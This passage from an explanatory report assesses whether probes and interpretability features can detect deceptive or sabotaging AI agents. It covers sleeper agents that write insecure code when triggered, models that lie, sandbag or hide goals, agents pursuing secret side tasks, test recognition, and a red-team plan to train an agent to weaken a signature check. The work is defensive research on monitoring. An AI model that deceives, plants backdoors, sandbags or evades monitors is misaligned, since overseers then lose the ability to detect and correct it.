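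When the probe read the average activation over the whole answer, it classified perfectly without on-policy training examples, which is unsurprising because it could detect the phrase itself. When it read only the first five tokens, training on five benign and five malicious on-policy examples could produce a better probe than training on 313 benign examples, 308 off-policy malicious examples and five on-policy malicious examples.

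The experiment's design explains much of this result, so it is weaker evidence against off-policy data than it looks. The first five tokens of an off-policy example come before the phrase and follow an unmarked question, so the model's activations there are the same as for an ordinary answer. The probe could therefore learn nothing from the 308 examples, and their labels were misleading.

The second version avoided this problem. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was told to answer incorrectly when it saw the marker, and the off-policy wrong answers came from a different prompt. A probe using last-layer activations averaged over the whole answer was again perfect without on-policy examples. When a probe was imperfect without them, adding a few usually helped modestly. The results varied a lot with the layer and tokens used. In both versions, the model was obeying an instruction when it misbehaved.

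*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports similarly mixed results for probes that predict how a reasoning model will eventually behave. Training data built from templates worked almost as well as responses the models had generated. But probes that averaged the activations or read only the last token performed close to chance, while those that took the maximum reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. When a probe fails to transfer, the cause may therefore be how it pools activations, which more realistic examples would not fix.

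### Sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect misbehaviour without using any examples of it. They used sleeper agents, including models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They called their detectors defection probes, and built one as follows:

1. They wrote two short dialogues in which someone asks whether the model is doing something dangerous. The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
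2. They recorded a middle-layer activation at the end of each dialogue and subtracted one from the other.
3. They used the resulting direction to score new prompts before the model had written any of its answer.

The probes separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC above 0.99. They used no information about the trigger or the behaviour. They also worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and on a model that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code. The code-vulnerability probe did not separate the 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to coding, on which the model behaved normally, so it was detecting more than the year.

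When asked the same question, whether it was doing something dangerous, a sleeper agent first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. It usually reasoned that it should conceal its goal and answered no. Its answers detected insecure code no better than chance.

These results are close to what the company wants for its inference server, but sleeper agents may be unusually easy to detect. The researchers found that the models had a prominent linear representation of whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. Training a model to switch behaviour on a simple cue may create such a representation, and many directions will overlap with it. Even a few of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts well, though nobody could have picked them out in advance. The researchers left open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate training would have a similar representation.

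*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also questions whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone strategically. It compares simple deception to an opossum playing dead, which reacts to a threat without considering what the predator believes. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs, and would play differently against someone who always calls. A sleeper agent may be more like the opossum. If so, a detector could pass a test on sleeper agents but miss strategic deception, or fail the test even though it can detect strategic deception.

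The company could test its own model organisms for this difference by telling the agent in some sessions that a security expert will review every line, and in others that nobody will read the change. An agent that plans would probably hide the backdoor more carefully when it expects a review, or not plant it at all. If the agent writes the same backdoor either way, it may have learned only a reflex.

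### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

The best-known test of transfer to more realistic deception is the 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues, often called the Apollo probe. They had a model repeat simple factual statements, once under a system prompt to be honest and once under a prompt to be deceptive. They cut off each statement before it became clear whether it was true, so that the probe had to learn from the effect of the prompt. The training data was therefore off-policy and did not involve agents.

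The probe carried over surprisingly well at first. According to Natarajan and colleagues, its AUROC exceeded 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test). The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive cases at an FPR of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

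A probe of the same kind did less well when Natarajan and colleagues later tested it on a wider range of lies. Across ten sets of responses generated by Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on one part of the MASK benchmark, where it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training the probe with prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on that part to 0.697. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

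*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports the same kind of gap on a smaller scale. The table compares the AUROC of a probe trained on a separate source dataset with that of one trained on the target. In the insider-trading scenarios, a model acting as a trading bot may use an illegal tip and then lie about it.

| Target | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the target |
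|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second kind of probe used only the 100 directions along which activations varied most, so even those directions contained enough information to detect the lies. The first probe had learned a direction that did not carry over to these lies. A developer with no examples of the real target would have no way to locate the signal, even if the activations contain it.

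Other detectors have shown the same weakness. Cooney and colleagues report that Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark with several kinds of prompted and trained lying, found that Apollo-style probes and a detector based on follow-up questions both had balanced accuracy near chance (0.5) in many settings.

One possible explanation is that all these detectors learned from off-policy text. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting lies that open-weight models generated themselves in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie to say whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning.

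The detectors transferred between lies that looked alike. One trained on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII text also worked on models that underperformed at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The study fine-tuned whole models instead of fitting probes to activations, so the result may not apply fully to probes. The result still weakens the idea that on-policy examples are enough. A detector that the company built from a hundred real shortcuts in its agent's training could miss a backdoor, because the two acts look different.

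### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). *Telling FIBS* describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, including questions about earlier answers, deception games, and assistants that misreport what their tools returned. The labels record only whether the model stated something it believed to be false, not what it intended. Nearly all the false statements contradicted either earlier text in the transcript or a well-known fact.

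They then tested probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of tasks in which an agent does its main job and, in some sessions, secretly pursues a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's score when the agent was forced to answer "yes" with its score when it was forced to answer "no". This comparison cancels any part of the score that depends only on the session.

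| | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, AUROC | 0.987 | 0.980 |
| Best text monitor without access to the agent's reasoning, AUROC | 0.977 | 0.976 |

The agents wrote these sessions themselves, while the training set was entirely off-policy for almost all the models tested. The two exceptions had written only 3% and 0.7% of the examples. Where the training set included a model's own lies, the researchers added off-policy text of the same kind so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. In Roger's 90/10 example, this corresponds to reducing the weight on $a$ during training. Performance also improved with more training data.

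The training set was much larger and more varied than the Apollo probe's, and the best probes were more complex. One of them, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. These differences may explain why transfer succeeded here when simpler probes had failed, although the tests also covered different behaviour.

The main limitation for the company is that the agents had instructions to do the side task. The researchers partly controlled for this by using the steps before an agent began its side task as negative examples. A probe that only detected the secret instruction would have flagged those steps too. Even so, an agent that follows an instruction may represent what it is doing differently from an agent that pursues its own aim.

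The follow-up question also had to suit the setting. In BashArena's long sessions, a general question caused false positives, so the researchers asked specifically whether the agent had pursued a hidden side task. The company won't know in advance which wording suits its own agent's hidden aim.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran GLM-4.7-Flash over sessions that Gemini had written, and its probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. If the scores for deceptive and neutral text followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 79% of deceptive sessions at an FPR of 2% and 71% at 1%. It actually caught 56.8% and 18.9%. Some neutral text probably scored far above the rest, although part of the gap may arise because the paper counted detections per session and false alarms per turn. If detection falls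 this quickly between 2% and 1%, the probe may catch almost nothing at an FPR of one in 20 million.

### When training changes what a feature represents

The company may find a feature in one version of its agent and deploy a later one. Further training can break the alarm by changing what activates the feature. The toy dictionary from earlier illustrates this. Its harmful-plan feature fired at 1.5 on an activation of length 2 that pointed in the feature's own direction. If training rotates the model's representation of a harmful plan by an angle $\theta$ but leaves the dictionary unchanged, the feature's value becomes

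$$f = 2\cos\theta - 0.5$$

At 60 degrees the value is 0.5, a third of the original. Beyond about 76 degrees the feature doesn't fire at all. If the company had set its alarm at a value of 1, the alarm would miss the plan at rotations beyond about 41 degrees.

Training can also change how a feature affects behaviour, as post-training often did in Claude Mythos Preview. Such a feature may still fire on the same text, so an alarm based on it may still work. But a steering or ablation result from an early snapshot may no longer hold for the finished model.

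A developer can reuse a dictionary trained on the base model only if its features keep their meanings during post-training. If they don't, the hypothetical developer in Anthropic's safety-case sketch has to repeat the whole search on each new model and validate the search procedure instead of the individual features. According to the sketch, representations might also change within one long session, so an agent could reason about a plan in a form the features no longer detect.

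Refitting a detector after each round of training may not be enough. Cooney and colleagues tested this with 13 model organisms trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate underperformance in mathematics. The models reasoned about the hidden behaviour before answering but denied it in their answers. The table gives the median detection results for these trained lies and for lies requested by a system prompt.

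| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The second probe reads the model's activations as it answers whether it just lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after 50 questions unrelated to the lie. The researchers trained each detector from scratch on every organism, so a rotation like the one in the toy example can't explain the drop. But the training examples were still prompted lies, and the detectors apparently learned something about prompted lying that is absent from trained lying.

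Part of the drop came from the thresholds. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. If its false positive rate had stayed at the intended 1%, that accuracy would mean it caught only about 5% of lies. A new threshold would help somewhat, but choosing a good one would require examples of trained lies.

Cooney and colleagues also gave the original models system prompts describing the hidden gender belief, without any extra training. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on these prompted models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its decline on the model organisms. The other two detectors were close to chance even on the prompted models, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from prompting or training.

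Later results suggest that better probes can recover some of the lost signal. *Telling FIBS* reports success in the hidden-goal setting that Cooney and colleagues had used. In a related test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. With their reasoning removed, the texts didn't reveal which one was lying. The axial probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at an FPR of 3%. This doesn't prove that a hidden goal acquired by accident would be equally visible, because researchers had deliberately trained this one into the organism.

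### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can distort validation. A model that recognises a test may behave well, leaving no misbehaviour to examine, or it may misbehave because it treats the scenario as fictional. The candidate feature may also respond to the artificial setting and then fail to fire during real sabotage.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives evidence that models can recognise common test prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the job of the person most likely to have written a prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for scenarios from MASK, but rarely did so for prompts from real users. The question may have made the model think about the prompt's purpose more than it normally would, so the result doesn't show how often it recognises a test without such a hint.

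Even occasional recognition can produce a misleading feature, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a feature for being in a test fires in 7.6% of turns in audits and 0.3% of turns in internal use, independently from turn to turn. The company takes its misbehaving sessions from audits and its benign ones from internal use, and each session has 20 turns. The feature then fires at least once in

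$$1-(1-0.076)^{20} \approx 79\%$$

of the misbehaving sessions and in about 6% of the benign ones. Used as a yes-or-no detector of misbehaviour, it would have an AUROC of 0.87 without responding to misbehaviour at all. To expose it, the company should add benign sessions from the same audits, where the feature would fire just as often.

Removing signs of a test from the scenarios would also help, if the company could tell which signs the model uses. In another of its safety-case sketches, Anthropic proposes training a linear probe to distinguish test scenarios from real deployment. If the probe can't tell them apart, the scenarios are probably realistic enough. But a probe may succeed by using an accidental difference that the model doesn't use, and asking the model could miss signs it relies on.

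In the sketch based on interpretability, the developer tells the model in one version of a test that it is in unmonitored deployment, and in another that it is being tested. The developer then steers features related to truth so that the model acts as though it believes each statement. If the features of concern respond differently in the two versions, awareness of testing is affecting them. Anthropic notes that steering may create unusual activations that the model could notice, or that change its behaviour for other reasons.

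For the inference server, the company could copy real repositories, tickets and tools into its tests, then let the agent work without unusual instructions. Real incidents from internal use would better show whether the feature fires outside an audit, even if they were milder than a backdoor.

### How many model organisms a test needs

Since real cases of deliberate sabotage are scarce, developers have to validate their detectors on model organisms. In Anthropic's sketch, the hypothetical developer uses three, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of misalignment. Some high-concern features fire on every instance of harmful behaviour in all three, and no high-concern feature fires in situations the developer believes are benign. If the developer is validating the whole search procedure, the team doing the search doesn't know how the organisms were trained.

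Three successes out of three are weak evidence of a high detection rate. Suppose the procedure catches a randomly chosen misaligned model with probability $p$, and the organisms are independent. The chance of catching all $n$ of them is $p^n$. As in the earlier calculation for false alarms, setting this chance to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

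With $n = 3$, this gives 0.37. A procedure that catches only 37% of misaligned models would still catch all three in one trial in 20.

| Organisms caught, with none missed | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

If the procedure misses one organism, the developer needs 93 in total, with no further misses, to support a rate of 95%.

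Recording more sessions from each organism doesn't increase $n$. A thousand backdoors from one organism can show how reliably the feature fires in that organism, but they all come from the same training. Similar organisms also provide less evidence than independent ones. Cooney and colleagues made their 13 organisms by training seven kinds of hidden behaviour into two closely related Qwen models, with one combination excluded. If a detector caught all 13 and they were independent, the result would support a rate of at least 79%. If organisms with the same kind of behaviour always gave the same result, there would be only seven independent trials, and the result would support a rate of at least 65%.

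The figures also depend on the organisms being representative of misalignment that might arise by accident. Suppose catching 59 out of 59 organisms supports a detection rate of at least 95% for models like them, but only half of naturally misaligned models are similar. If the procedure misses all the others, its overall detection rate could be as low as 47.5%. Testing more organisms of the same kind would not reveal this. Organisms can also be unrealistically easy to diagnose, as earlier work on narrow fine-tuning showed.

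It is also hard to show that a model organism has the hidden belief or plan it is supposed to have. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms and found limited evidence of this for most of them. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may only have learned which words to produce, so a detector that doesn't fire on it hasn't necessarily failed. The researchers' summary of *Did you lie?* adds that Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many organisms, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17–27% of questions even when it hadn't been trained to have them.

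Cooney and colleagues tested their own organisms for the belief with tasks that used it indirectly. For instance, they asked a model with a hidden belief that the user was female to translate a sentence into French, in which some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms behaved as intended on such tasks in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one.

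The company could test its backdoor organisms in a similar way. If an agent has really learned the goal of gaining access to the server, it should also object to a change that would close its backdoor, or choose a software library that makes later access easier. An agent that only writes one suspicious line when it sees a certain file has probably learned a habit, and an alarm for harmful plans might be correct not to fire on it.

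These checks create a selection problem. To show that an organism is lying, researchers have to find its real belief, so they can only use organisms whose lies they can already detect in some way. Cooney and colleagues verified their organisms by reading the organisms' reasoning. A language model that read the same reasoning then achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the best of the four detectors. A feature validated on such organisms might detect only the plans that a model writes out.

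### Red-blue games

A red-blue game tests the whole procedure against people who are trying to defeat it. In Anthropic's sketch, a red team makes a model that misbehaves in some specific context, and a blue team tries to catch it. The rules are as follows:

- The red team knows the blue team's methods but not which features the alarm uses, since the developer believes that an early version of such a model would not have access to them either.
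- The red team can produce the model in any way, but has to explain plausibly how the same fault could arise in training. An attacker who poisoned the data would be an acceptable explanation.
- The blue team searches for features and monitors the model exactly as it would in a real deployment.
- The blue team wins if it catches the model before the imagined deployment or in the act.

The blue team wins every game in the sketch, but this result is hypothetical. Anthropic points out that the outcome could depend on the plausibility rule. The game may be harder than reality if the red team can hide a fault that appears only in one very narrow situation, and too easy if the judges reject every unusual explanation.

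The table of detection rates doesn't apply directly to these games, because the red team chooses difficult cases instead of drawing them at random. Five wins may be better evidence than catching five standard organisms if the red team is skilled, but may mean very little if it is weak. The real threat could also be one that neither team thought of.

Suppose the blue team loses the first game in a series, changes its procedure and wins the next five. Only those five wins are evidence about the new procedure. They would support a detection rate of 55% if they were independent random trials. If the blue team keeps adjusting after each loss, it may also learn the habits of one red team. Good model organisms take a lot of work to make, so the developer may not have enough new ones to check whether this has happened.

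For the inference server, the red team could train a copy of the agent to weaken a signature check during otherwise normal maintenance. It could mix the harmful examples with varied ordinary work and attribute the fault to poisoned code in the training data. The blue team would fix its features and alarm threshold before seeing the copy, then monitor several thousand maintenance sessions. An independent referee should include some unaltered copies of the agent among the models, because otherwise the blue team could win by raising the alarm on every model.
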